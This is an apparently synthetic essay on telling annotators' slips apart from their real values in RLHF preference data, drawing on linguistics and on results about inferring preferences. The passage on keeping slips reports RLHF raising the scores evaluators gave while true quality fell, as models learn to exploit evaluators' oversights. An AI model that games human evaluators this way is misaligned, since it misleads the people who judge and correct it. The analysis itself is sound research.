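# Separating performance errors from genuine values in human preference data

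## Preference labels, grammatical competence and what counts as a slip

Developers train chatbots and similar AI systems partly on human judgments. A person, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same request and records which is better, or scores a single response. This record is called a preference label, and training on these labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is appealing because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. But people make mistakes, and a method that treats every judgment as correct also trains the system on the mistakes. Linguists have faced a similar problem since the 1960s. They ask speakers whether sentences sound right, and many of them think some answers reflect an overloaded memory more than the speaker's language.

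Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to cut a recipe for twelve people down to four. One response is warm and clear, but divides every quantity by four. The other is stilted, but correctly divides by three. An annotator near the end of a long shift picks the warm one. She can do the arithmetic and would have chosen the other response if she had checked the numbers. Another user wants an opinion on a business plan. One response opens with praise and gets to the problems slowly, while the other states in its first line that the plan will lose money, and why. Most annotators prefer the gentle response. One man prefers the blunt one, and still prefers it after rereading both, because he thinks people who ask for an opinion deserve a frank one.

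If everyone else picked the correct recipe, the data look the same in both cases, with one annotator disagreeing with the rest. Anyone cleaning the data would want to discount her label (give it less weight, remove it or reverse it) and keep his.

### How labels become a reward

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the standard pipeline into four steps. Annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people judged the same output, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. They then use the results to build a reward model, which scores any response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but depend on the labels just as heavily.

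The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give it in its plain form: the probability that a user prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. A more general form multiplies that difference by a rationality parameter, β, which expresses how closely choices follow the rewards:

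P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the correct recipe has a reward of 2 for our annotator and the faulty one a reward of 1. She picks the correct recipe about 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and 50% when β is 0. In training, developers start from the labels they collected and adjust the rewards to make those labels as probable as possible.

The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which become rarer as the gap in reward grows and average out over many labels. A missed division may not follow this pattern. Suppose the warm prose is so smooth that 60 out of 100 annotators overlook the error and choose the faulty recipe. With β at 1, the best fit puts that recipe ahead by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. No positive value of β changes the sign, and more labels of the same kind only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

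Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the RLHF pipeline assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Researchers have argued a good deal about how to combine labels, but the problem arises earlier, when a label fails to capture a preference that the annotator really has.

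### Knowing a language and using it

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. His theory describes an idealised speaker who is unaffected by memory limits, distraction and error. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and linguists, like children learning the language, have to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered. Reward modelling poses a similar problem, because it has to infer what annotators value from their labels, and β is its only account of performance.

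Chomsky calls a sentence acceptable if it is natural and immediately comprehensible without pencil and paper, and grammatical if the rules of the language generate it. Both come in degrees, and the degrees do not always match. *Revisited Linguistic Intuitions* quotes an example: "The rat the cat the dog chased ate died." Most people who see this sentence for the first time will call it gibberish, but it has a definite meaning: a dog chased a cat, the cat ate a rat, and the rat died. "The rat the cat ate died" is ordinary English, if inelegant, and the rule that lets a clause follow "the rat" also lets one follow "the cat", so the longer sentence is grammatical too. Linguists call it doubly centre-embedded, because one clause sits in the middle of a second, which sits in the middle of a third.

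Chomsky argued that English grammar doesn't forbid deeply nested sentences, partly because no sensible rule would exclude them. A cap on how often a rule may apply would fail, since the same difficulty arises when several different rules apply once each. He attributed the difficulty to limited memory. A device with limited memory can handle a chain that keeps branching in one direction, however long it gets, as in "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat that died". Nesting is harder because the device has to hold each unfinished clause while it works through the next one. In "The rat that the cat that the dog chased ate died", three nouns still lack their verbs when the reader reaches "chased".

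Nesting a clause inside another of the same type also seemed to him worse than other nesting, which a finite memory alone does not explain. He suggested that the mind has trouble starting a procedure it is already running. This claim about memory may be wrong, but it can be tested. Attributing errors to performance keeps the grammar simple but requires extra assumptions about memory and processing, and those assumptions need their own evidence. Without it, critics of the distinction have complained, performance becomes a wastebasket for whatever the theory can't handle. Developers could easily misuse "slip" in the same way, to dismiss labels they don't like.

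Conversely, speakers accept some ungrammatical sentences, including centre-embedded ones that are missing a verb. Linguists cannot measure grammaticality directly, so they infer it. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) treat it as one possible element in an acceptability judgment, alongside others such as semantic plausibility and processing difficulty, and say that researchers cannot observe it on its own in an experiment.

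A speaker who says that the rat sentence seems bad is correctly reporting an impression. A linguist would be making an error if she took that report to mean that the sentence is ungrammatical. Similarly, an annotator who picks the warm recipe answers truthfully if her instructions ask only which response she likes, but makes a mistake if they ask which is more accurate. In either case, the label is a poor guide to what she would want from a recipe.

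### Slips and their look-alikes

A slip is a judgment that departs from the person's own standard because of a limit on performance, such as running out of attention or forgetting the start of one response by the time she finishes the other. An error about the boiling point of a solvent she had never heard of would instead be ignorance. Correcting it would take a fact-check, because a second reading would not help her.

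Majority agreement can't be the standard for what counts as a slip. Nearly everyone balks at the rat sentence, so by that standard the rare reader who parsed it correctly would be in error. The designers' views can't be the standard either, even in pipelines where those views determine which labels are correct. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They might extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, in which case the designers may overrule them freely. They might provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they might have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. If the designers want gentle feedback and treat annotators as extensions of themselves, the man who prefers blunt answers has given them a wrong label, but he hasn't slipped. Two common checks compare annotators' labels with answers the designers wrote or with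 other annotators' labels, and neither measures slips.

A better check is to ask annotators whether they stand by their labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for inference labels, which record whether one statement follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their explanation. The annotators reaffirmed 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations. This test for errors comes close to the definition of a slip, but the annotators had by then read their colleagues' reasoning, so some may have changed their minds rather than caught a lapse. The test also suits inference better than business plans, because inference questions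 more often have a right answer.

Odd labels also have sources other than slips, and each calls for different treatment. One is systematic bias, a steady pull in one direction, such as towards the longer response or the one that appeared first. Chomsky counts both random and characteristic errors as performance errors, so a linguist might well group biases with slips. Someone repairing a dataset needs to separate them, because a slip should disappear when the annotator has more time or rereads the responses, while a bias towards long answers may persist however often she rereads. If she is told about this bias and replies that she does like long answers, the pattern reflects a real preference.

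A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of rating a chatbot's reply to "Hello". An annotator must enter some number but may have no standard for choosing it. Without a standard, the rating can't be a slip, and any "corrected" label would be invented.

An annotator with a constructed preference forms a view while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. A neutral reply about whether some celebrity is a good role model can look balanced or evasive, depending on which thought comes first, and the same person may score it high in one session and middling in another without being careless in either. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such answers as a partial signal of what the annotator cares about. Constructed preferences are harder to fit into the linguistic analogy, because Chomsky's speaker has a grammar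 before anyone asks about a sentence, whereas the annotator may have had several relevant concerns and no settled way of weighing them.

Other disagreements reflect a real difference in values, as with the lone supporter of the blunt answer. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in two preference datasets and concluded that most came from individual taste or unclear requests, and a minority from annotator error. They also complicate the recipe case by noting that, while errors in a response can be hard to spot, people who spot the same error can disagree about how much it matters. An annotator who forgives a wrong date in a charming wedding toast may have noticed the error and decided that the charm matters more.

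Existing taxonomies of disagreement don't quite make these distinctions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes both lapses of attention and unclear guidelines as noise, and separates them from disagreement that comes from personal beliefs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists preferences and errors together under "annotator factors", and separately distinguishes systematic from random variation. The second distinction is useful to a modeller, because a model can learn systematic variation. But it doesn't isolate slips, which can also be systematic. For example, people consistently have trouble with centre-embedded sentences.

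### Keeping a slip, discounting a value

A developer sorting labels may keep a slip by mistake, and the system then learns to produce whatever caused it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which human evaluators saw a gain of 9.4 after RLHF while the true score fell by 1.8. Biases or ignorance could also produce such a gap, but the faulty recipe shows how slips might contribute. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, and fluent responses that contain errors will score well if evaluators miss the errors.

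The opposite failure is overcorrection, which means discounting a judgment that did express the person's values. Reversing such a label does more harm than removing it. If six annotators favour one response and four favour the other, removing one of the six labels leaves a majority of five to four, while reversing it leaves a tie. Overcorrection is also hard to detect afterwards, because the cleaned data show more agreement and so look better. Some sociolinguists argue that the competence–performance distinction has served to privilege the speech of prestigious groups and dismiss everyone else's as faulty performance. Annotators from places where blunt answers are considered polite could have their judgments dismissed in the same way.

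### Is there a competence to find?

Some linguists reject the distinction between competence and performance. On usage-based accounts, what Chomsky's followers call competence is built up from the sentences a person has heard and said, so there is no separate system for performance to obscure. A parallel view of values would hold that they are just patterns in what people choose. It would then be hard to say in what sense an unusual label was mistaken.

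Philosophers have a narrower disagreement about why a speaker's linguistic intuitions count as evidence. One traditional answer is that competence produces them more or less directly, with some noise. Michael Devitt rejects this. As Gross and Culbertson report his position, linguistic intuitions are quick, theory-laden judgments like any others, so people with better theories of language should have more reliable intuitions. In an earlier experiment, Culbertson and Gross had tested this prediction on 73 sentences with four groups: experienced syntax researchers, students with some syntax, people who had taken cognitive science but no syntax, and college-educated people with neither. Ratings were consistent within and across all the groups except the one with no background, so expertise beyond some basic background made no visible difference.

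Devitt replied that some participants may have taken the question to be about grammar, and that experts might still do better on harder sentences. Gross and Culbertson answered that their instructions asked what people would or could say, and that linguists mostly work from acceptability judgments and then infer grammaticality. They also argued that researchers can use intuitions as evidence without first explaining why they are evidence, as long as the judgments fit with other evidence and theories built on them keep succeeding.

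Gross and Culbertson suspect that the group with no background had not understood or applied the instructions as intended, and note that this group represents the vast majority of speakers. This matters for preference labels because the group probably represents many annotators too. An odd label from such a person might reflect a different understanding of the task, which is neither a slip nor a difference in values. Gross and Culbertson's defence of intuitions is also harder to apply to preference labels than it seems. Linguists can check a theory of grammar's predictions about new sentences, but it is less obvious what independent test could confirm a theory of what an annotator values.

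Nobody appears to have compared acceptability judgments with preference labels directly, so whether the linguists' methods transfer is untested. Recent AI work applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to models rather than to preference labels. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) stresses that good performance doesn't prove competence and poor performance doesn't rule it out, since a student can pass an exam by cheating or know the material and freeze. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case about models that fail a test because of its format, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates producing acceptable answers from producing them for the right reasons. The most closely related study, by a team that included Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, gave three versions of GPT-3 a set of psycholinguistic tasks,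 including judging sentences. The RLHF-trained version responded in a markedly more human-like way, even in the errors it made. This could mean that human performance limits pass through the labels into the model, but the study examined only the models' outputs, not the labels.

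## Theory: what choices alone can reveal about values

In the recipe example, 60 out of 100 annotators chose the faulty version because they overlooked the arithmetic, but the labels don't record the reason. Someone who had only the labels could just as well conclude that most people care more about warm prose than about correct quantities. So far, theorists have found that no amount of data of the same kind can decide between these explanations unless the developer adds assumptions that the data can't check.

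### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her reasoning ability along with every bias, lapse and blind spot. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the behaviour, then

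p(R) = π

The observer wants to infer R from π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer still can't recover R, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell what either number is. Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

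Take an annotator who picks correct recipes in the morning and the warm, faulty one at the end of her shift. The sensible explanation is that she wants correct recipes and stops checking the numbers when she is tired. Three other explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

- She is perfectly rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. She wanted a correct recipe at ten o'clock and a faulty one at five, and she has never made a mistake.
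- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Everything she does is what she least wants.
- She is indifferent. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.

Any explanation of a person's choices, including the sensible one, can be changed to reverse both her values and her ability to act on them, and it will still explain the same choices. For example, someone who usually ends up with correct recipes might hate them and be very bad at getting what she wants.

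The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity, because its formula contains only the product of β and the difference in reward. The model predicts that 60% of annotators will choose the faulty recipe if β is 1 and that recipe's reward is 0.41 higher than the correct one's, or if β is −1 and its reward is 0.41 lower. The second interpretation ranks the recipes correctly, but it is implausible as a general account of annotators because it implies that they tend to choose what they value less. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is reasonable, but the labels provide no evidence for it.

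An AI system that picked the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

These alternatives look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived theories in favour of simpler ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but believing it would do no harm because its predictions are the same. Two explanations of behaviour, however,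 can make identical predictions and still give an AI system opposite goals. A reader commenting below the post imagines a system that decides people don't really want their morning coffee and drink it out of weakness. The same reasoning could lead it to decide that people really want heroin and avoid it by mistake.

Preferring simpler explanations also tends to favour the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. If a pair fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward generates that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations each need little more than a program for the behaviour and an instruction such as "choose the maximum" or "the reward is always zero", so they are about as simple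 as any explanation can be.

The sensible explanation needs more detail because it must specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgment. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect, why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who was more susceptible. The contrived explanations don't need these details because they treat every choice as perfect or every choice as the worst possible.

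Other measures of simplicity don't fix the problem. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the indifferent explanation remains as simple as before, and so do the other two after a small change to the set-up. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours indifference, because zero is the simplest possible reward. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the rational and anti-rational explanations. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a mixture that treats the annotator as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half.

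Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. In support, they point out that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour. This is good evidence that the sensible explanation is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest description of it might involve people's wants and limitations, in which case the contrived explanations would have to contain the sensible one.

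The reversed explanation would remain plausible even then, because it adds only a couple of minus signs. Suppose they add three bits to its length, and each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability. The theory that the annotator hates correct recipes would then start out an eighth as probable as the theory that she likes them, and observing more of her choices would not change that ratio.

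To get any further, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs, which can't be learned from observation, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples are "People usually choose what they prefer" and "Choosing a recipe for its tone at the end of a long shift is a mistake." People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share many of these assumptions.

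Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how many labelled examples a machine would need to tell biases from preferences. In his optimistic scenario, a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach it enough to interpret psychology papers and novels, and it learns the rest from those. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too similar for a few examples to separate them. He thinks anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste. The machine would then need to grasp the distinction already in order to learn it from psychology papers. Otherwise, the papers would just be more human behaviour to predict. Language models can now discuss anchoring fluently, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario, but it doesn't show that they would correctly judge whether an annotator's liking for long answers is a bias or a preference.

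### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however bizarre. An annotator is a more limited thing. She reads two responses, notices some of the differences between them, and picks one. A model restricted to this process might be expected to make her values recoverable, but Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, finds that it doesn't. In his model,

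log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × true difference

The default covers anything that tilts the choice regardless of merit, such as the order of the responses or an eye-catching format. Attention plays the same role as β but varies from one comparison to the next. The model assumes attention is never negative, which excludes anti-rational annotators. The true difference is the gap between the two responses once the annotator has taken in everything relevant.

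The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which getting information takes effort and people get only as much as seems worthwhile. In the basic version, attention is 1 divided by the effort required, so a check that takes a lot of effort gets little attention. Xing defines the true difference by the criterion the developers intended, which may not be the annotator's own. The man who prefers blunt answers could therefore look inattentive in this model when he simply disagrees with the developers.

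Suppose two correct recipes differ slightly in style. The true difference is 0.1, and attention is 1 because style is easy to see. In another pair, one recipe has a serious error, so the true difference is 2, but finding the error takes a lot of arithmetic, so attention is only 0.05. With no default, the log-odds are 0.1 in both cases, and about 52.5% of annotators choose the better recipe. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the recipes are close, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley–Terry model treats both pairs as close, although the hidden error matters far more than the difference in style.

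Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. Suppose a developer knows the size of the true difference between the recipes but not its direction. By Xing's formula, finding the direction with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 325 labels in either of these cases. Halving attention raises the minimum to about 1,300, and at zero attention no number of labels is enough.

A default can also lead most annotators to choose the worse response. Suppose the correct recipe is better by 1, attention is 0.2, and warm prose contributes a default of −0.61. The log-odds of choosing the correct recipe are then −0.41, so 60% of annotators choose the faulty one.

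### When correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Attention can distort a ranking even if there are no defaults and every majority is right. For example, three recipes, A, B and C, might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A has the correct quantities and an adjusted cooking time, B has the correct quantities but not the adjusted time, and C has the wrong quantities. B and C list the same ingredients in the same order, so an annotator comparing them easily notices the wrong amounts in C. A gives its quantities in grams while the others use cups, so comparing it with either of them is tedious.

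In Xing's example, on which this story hangs, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The developers sample the three pairs equally often and fit a Bradley–Terry model, setting C's reward to zero. For small ε, the best fit satisfies two equations, with a and b as the fitted rewards of A and B:

2a − b = 2ε
2b − a = 4ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The model therefore ranks B above A, although most annotators preferred A to B.

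| Pair | True difference | Attention | Observed log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

B's easy win over C pulls B's score up, A's narrow win over C holds A's score down, and the direct comparison between A and B isn't enough to outweigh these effects. The reversal also happens when ε is larger. At ε = 0.4, about 60% of annotators prefer A to each of the others and 88% prefer B to C, and an exact fit still puts B on top. The developers would have recovered the right order with less data. If they had never compared A with C, the model would have fitted perfectly, with rewards of 6ε for A, 5ε for B and 0 for C.

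No set of rewards can produce these log-odds. If each log-odds value were a difference between two rewards, the values around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would add up to zero, because every reward would be added once and subtracted once. Here they add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Xing proves that a single set of rewards can exactly match the log-odds if and only if the values around every loop add up to zero. Developers can check this in their own data.

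Biased labels can still pass the test. If annotators add a bonus to every response in a familiar format, the bonuses cancel around each loop just as real rewards do. Labels can also fail the test when no one has made an error. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that cycles can occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A developer who discounted labels until they passed the test could easily be removing real differences in values.

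Xing's last and most discouraging result about the fitted rewards is that any rewards can fit any data, given the right defaults. For example, the three recipes could have rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, which ranks them exactly backwards. With attention set to 1 everywhere, defaults of 1 + ε for A over B, 2 + ε for A over C and 1 + 5ε for B over C would still reproduce the observed log-odds perfectly. If defaults are ruled out, the majority must favour the better response, but the size of the difference remains unknown. A could be worth 2 or 100, with attention adjusted to match. A larger reward model won't help, because the labels fit all these explanations equally well, and a prior over rewards will only favour whichever explanations the developer built it to favour.

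### The Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. From 57,477 comparisons between 64 language models, he dropped the 31% that were ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. He then split the log-odds into a part that some set of rewards could produce and a remainder that circulates around loops.

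The leftover part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Some of this would occur by chance, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a Bradley–Terry model. The leftover share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one of every twenty. The p-value for the real data was 0.008. The result held with minimums of 50 and 200 votes per pair, but weakened to p = 0.06 when he counted ties as half a win for each side.

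The votes probably don't come from a single set of rewards, but a single set fits them closely. A vote can carry at most one bit of information, and the best Bradley–Terry fit loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for chance. The link to attention is also weak. Xing acknowledges that combining different people and prompts could produce the cycles by itself. He notes that the estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes effort, though that result alone was not statistically significant. There was no excess for mathematical prompts, which the attention theory doesn't easily explain, since mathematical errors can be just as hard to find. The test also compares whole models, so it reveals little about hidden errors in particular responses.

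### Evidence from outside the labels

Xing's results concern what developers can learn from labels they collect passively, but they can learn more from experiments. Suppose a developer shows the two recipes again and asks annotators to check the quantities, raising attention from 0.2 to 1. If the default stays at −0.61, the log-odds of choosing the correct recipe rise from −0.41 to 0.39, so most annotators now choose it. In Xing's model, any shift caused by raising attention alone must be towards the truly better response. However, it is difficult to change only attention. Asking annotators to check the quantities also hints that the developer cares about quantities, and annotators may choose what they think the developer wants.

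In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about users who learn from experience. Suppose a user has two options that succeed 60% and 20% of the time, but she mistakes half of all failures for successes, so she experiences success rates of 80% and 60%. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really succeed 80% and 60% of the time, so nobody who sees only the choices can tell the two users apart.

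An observer who can interfere can also make one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon the option, but a user with strong confirmation bias who already trusts it will explain away the failures and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can separate the two kinds of user as reliably as the observer likes, if the user starts out confident enough in the option. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user believes. For instance, a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will react to a run of failures as an unbiased user would.

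Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to such experiments, because it holds even for an observer who already knows how the person would respond to every hint and planted failure. The experiments become informative when we also assume that people choose more in line with their values when they notice more. This assumption is normative, though fairly safe.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he has the tens. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program with accurately named variables, her code would show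 whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but brains have no named variables.

Other sources of evidence, including response times, are easier to collect. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect one more than the other. For instance, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. Where the two differ, at least one must be an inaccurate guide to their values, but identifying which requires a further assumption.

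### Assumptions shared across people

For decades, economists have inferred preferences from behaviour by assuming that everyone is rational in the same way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and its counterpart in machine learning, and explains that both fields treat people as maximising expected reward given their beliefs, with random shocks to account for variation in their choices. Even under these assumptions, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but the approach can still be very useful. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers know their own roads, so assuming that they are roughly rational does little harm. The assumption is riskier for annotators judging answers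 they can't check, and a wrong model of the person can itself do harm.

Pooling people's choices also creates a problem when their values differ. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a general proof that pairwise labels can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that developers need rankings of three or more responses. In this example, full rankings would show the two groups.

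### Settling for competent preferences

Another approach is to stop looking for a person's one true set of values, as Charlie Steiner proposes in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Steiner calls a preference competent if treating someone as an agent who has it improves predictions of her behavior across a wide range of situations enough to justify the added complexity. The man who likes blunt answers has a competent preference for them if he chooses them on Monday and Friday, for business plans and for poems, regardless of the order in which the answers appear. A preference for faulty recipes that appears only at the end of a shift is much less useful for prediction. If someone's answer changes with the wording of the question or the order of the arguments, she may have no competent preference about it at all.

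This standard is attractive for preference labels because developers could estimate it from repeated judgments. But it measures stability, and some biases are very stable. An annotator who always favours the longer response without realising it would count as having a competent preference for length. The standard can also miss important values. Someone who cares deeply about fairness may be unsure what it requires, so her labels on fairness will be less consistent than her labels on punctuation.

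Steiner's own doubts concern AI systems trained on human labels. In his closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he writes that it is hard to describe what is wrong when such systems fail in terms of competent preferences. A system might learn to produce responses that people can't judge consistently. This wouldn't violate any competent preference, but something would clearly have gone wrong.

The proposal also relies on normative assumptions. Scoring explanations by prediction and simplicity alone would again allow those in which the annotator is rational, anti-rational or indifferent, so Steiner considers only models that give people preferences and recognisably human limitations. He accepts that this is a choice and thinks an AI system should make it by learning how people want to be modelled. For example, the annotator who favours length might say that she wants the system to treat this as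 a bias. Steiner lists how to learn such wishes and build them into a system as an unsolved problem.

### How linguists choose between grammars

Linguists face a similar problem with acceptability judgments. In "The dog chased the cat", one grammar might group "chased the cat" together and another might group "the dog chased", yet both could generate the same sentences. Asking speakers whether the sentence sounds right won't show which grammar is correct. A linguist could also propose a grammar that generates only the bad sentences, and suppose that speakers accept exactly the sentences their grammar doesn't generate. Nobody takes this proposal seriously, partly because people also use the sentences they accept, and partly because linguists assume that speakers mostly know their own language. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that assumption normative.

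Linguists use other kinds of evidence to choose between more plausible grammars. They test how a sentence can be rearranged. For example, "Chase the cat is what the dog did" suggests that the verb and its object belong together. They also ask what a sentence can mean and whom a pronoun can refer to, study children's mistakes, and measure reading times and brain activity.

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition also assume that all children start with the same capacity for language, since a child will learn whichever language she grows up with. This lets them use facts about Japanese as evidence about English grammar. Usage-based linguists dispute how much of that capacity is specific to language. The corresponding assumption for preference labels, that annotators share the same underlying values, has much weaker support. Even two sisters who speak the same dialect may disagree about whether to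 tell a friend that his business plan is hopeless.

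## Sentence-rating experiments: reliability, time and illusions

Linguists can also change a sentence and see which changes affect people's judgments. They have used such experiments to measure how consistent the judgments are and to work out which are slips.

### How a rating experiment works

To find out whether English speakers accept "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment", a linguist could ask a friend, but the friend might dislike the word "acknowledgment" or have a theory to defend. Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, wrote 36 sets of sentences on different subjects, with six versions in each set. Each participant saw one version from each set, so nobody compared versions side by side. Everyone rated six sentences of each type on a scale from 1 (extremely unnatural) to 7 (extremely natural).

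Participants also rated 72 fillers, which are extra sentences that hide the purpose of an experiment and encourage people to use more of the scale. Two-thirds of the fillers were grammatical, and the rest contained errors such as a missing word. Before each rating, participants answered a yes-or-no question about what the sentence mentioned. Zhang and Gibson excluded anyone who got more than a quarter of these questions wrong or gave every test sentence the same rating. About 50 people took part in each experiment, and the exclusions usually removed three or four.

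Other researchers use attention checks with an obvious answer. In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (2018), Langsford, Perfors and colleagues excluded people who preferred "Eva was killed from John" to "Eva was killed by John". A native speaker who gets this wrong has probably stopped paying attention or misunderstood the task, whereas an unusual answer to a harder question may be a considered view.

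People also use rating scales differently, so linguists often convert each person's ratings to z-scores. They subtract the person's average rating and divide by her standard deviation, which measures how widely her ratings vary. If Ann's ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and Ben's average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, then Ann's 6 and Ben's 5 both become 1. This helps if Ann just gives higher numbers for the same opinion, but if she finds more sentences acceptable than Ben does, it erases a real difference between them. A developer who standardised scores for chatbot responses could likewise erase the difference between an annotator with high standards and one who is easily pleased.

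The wording of the question also affects ratings. In *What Are (Un)Acceptability and (Un)Grammaticality?*, Tubau, Etxeberria and colleagues (2021) describe a later experiment led by Langsford. People gave more extreme ratings when they were instructed to judge grammaticality rather than acceptability.

### How reliable the ratings are

For decades, linguists relied mostly on their own and their colleagues' judgments, and critics doubted that ordinary speakers would agree. Sprouse and Almeida (2012) tested 469 judgments from a popular syntax textbook on 440 people with no training in linguistics and replicated at least 98% of them. With Schütze, they then tested a random sample of judgments from a leading journal on 936 people and found about 95% agreement.

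English judgments may be unusually well checked, because so many linguists speak the language. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, picked out published Hebrew and Japanese judgments that they found doubtful, and about half failed to replicate. Since they deliberately chose doubtful cases, this doesn't mean that half of all published judgments in those languages are wrong.

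Langsford and colleagues took 150 pairs of sentences from the same journal sample, each with one sentence that linguists had called acceptable and one that they hadn't. Some participants judged the sentences twice, with a picture puzzle in between to make them forget their answers, and a separate group judged them once. On a five-point scale, the verdict changed for 11 of the 150 pairs between the same participants' first and second attempts, and for 17 pairs between the two groups. In each case, the difference between the two sentences gained or lost statistical significance, but no pair reversed direction. The ratings correlated at 0.94 with those from the earlier study of journal judgments.

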